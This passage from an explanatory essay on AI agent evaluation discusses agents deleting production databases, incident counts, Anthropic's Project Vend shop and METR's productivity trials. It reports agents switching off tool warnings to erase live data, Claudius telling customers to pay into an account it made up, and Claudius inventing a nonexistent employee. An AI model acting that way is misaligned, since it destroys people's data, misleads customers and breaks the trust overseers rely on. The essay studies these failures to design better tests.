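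Erasing and rebuilding a database is a normal step in software development. In a mock environment it can solve the task without harm, so training there could reward the same command that destroys a company's records in production. Prisma adds that the warnings in database tools often name the option that switches them off, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. A better test would give the agent the same task twice, once with a disposable database and once with one that serves live customers, and count erasing the data as a failure only in the second case.

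### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera would need to know how many tasks agents had carried out to turn that number into a rate. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the total were a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if it were a billion.

The count is also uncertain. It is too low because companies have reasons to keep failures quiet. Successes get even less attention. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show, but newspapers would not have covered an agent that deleted the correct files. Near misses rarely become public either. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit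 on AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database.

People also disagree about what counts as an agent's failure. Nolan recounts a *Financial Times* report that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 occurred after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Amazon calls it a user error. Both could be right, since a user can be at fault for letting an agent act, as Grigorev says he was when he let the agent run the commands. The agents' own explanations don't settle the matter, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what caused the action. The PocketOS agent, for example, wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

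Old incidents also become less representative as models and safeguards change. Prisma has since made its tool harder to misuse. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan, runs the commands himself, and restores a backup into a new database every night to check that it works. That nightly copy would be a good place to test an agent, provided none of its credentials worked in production.

A single incident can disprove a claim that something can't happen and give developers a specific test to write. After reading about a lost state file or a token with too many permissions, the shop could immediately add the same problem to its mock.

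### A simulated vending business and an office shop

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, built Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The company then worked with Anthropic on a physical version, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose products, set prices, tracked stock and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs' employees filled the fridge.

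The shop lost money. Claudius turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15. After an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, metal objects became popular with customers, and Claudius priced them without research and sold them below cost. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

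Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the project gives a Vending-Bench score for the same model, so they don't measure a sim-to-real gap. They are more useful for identifying failures that depended on real customers. A simulation could include a customer who haggles, but it would include a fashion for tungsten cubes only if its designer anticipated one. Claudius could also have invented a payment account in a simulation, but the error would have gone unnoticed if the software credited every sale automatically. In another failure, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then spent part of the next day insisting that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

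The shop was also partly simulated. Claudius's email tool couldn't reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. An ordinary shop would have fewer such customers, but they might do more harm because they would be trying to steal rather than to amuse their colleagues.

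Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now look up what it had paid for each item, view customers' earlier orders and browse suppliers' websites. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

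Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the full revenue from a sale. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A test that counted only discounts would have made the manager look very successful.

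The agents also failed in new ways. Both were ready to agree on a fixed price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When a customer reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the customer as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a mock shop, the onion contract would probably have counted as a profitable sale, because the scoring would cover money and stock but not compliance with agricultural law.

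The models, tools and instructions all changed in the second phase, so it is hard to tell what improved the results. Some of the improvement may also have come from the employees, who had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic later handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. A simulator whose customers never change would miss both the employees' boredom and the reporters' new tactics. Anthropic writes that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far", though it used the real shop partly to find problems that developers could later test for more cheaply.

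### Benchmark scores and developers' time

METR has run randomised trials to measure how working with agents affects ordinary programming. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the first trial with a second one that began in August 2025.

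| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result was surprising because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software-repair benchmark, without help. METR (2026) later found what may be part of the explanation. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

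Maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. METR therefore scaled the results so that human work scored 100%. The models' success rates were then 24 points lower with maintainers than with automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before scaling. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise rejected code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

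The second trial probably underestimates how much AI helped. According to METR (2026), more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and doesn't affect the other six, it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving is only 12.5%. A field trial can therefore be misleading even when it uses real work, because users choose which work to include.

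Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they rely on people's impressions. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The first estimate falls within the period when developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. Both results could be right, since the respondents were different people and value is not the same as speed. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch between impressions and measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, cited by Nolan, nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers.

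METR has since used a more controlled design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making it 1.8 times as fast. This design required no one to work without AI and prevented participants from leaving out inconvenient tasks. However, the experiment covers only one task with an easily measured goal, so it is closer to a benchmark than the earlier trials were.

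*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far the finding applies to messier work.

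Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on tasks that Epoch AI needed done. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of benchmark results. This result is compatible with the speed-up in METR's experiment, because a model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee a lot of time.
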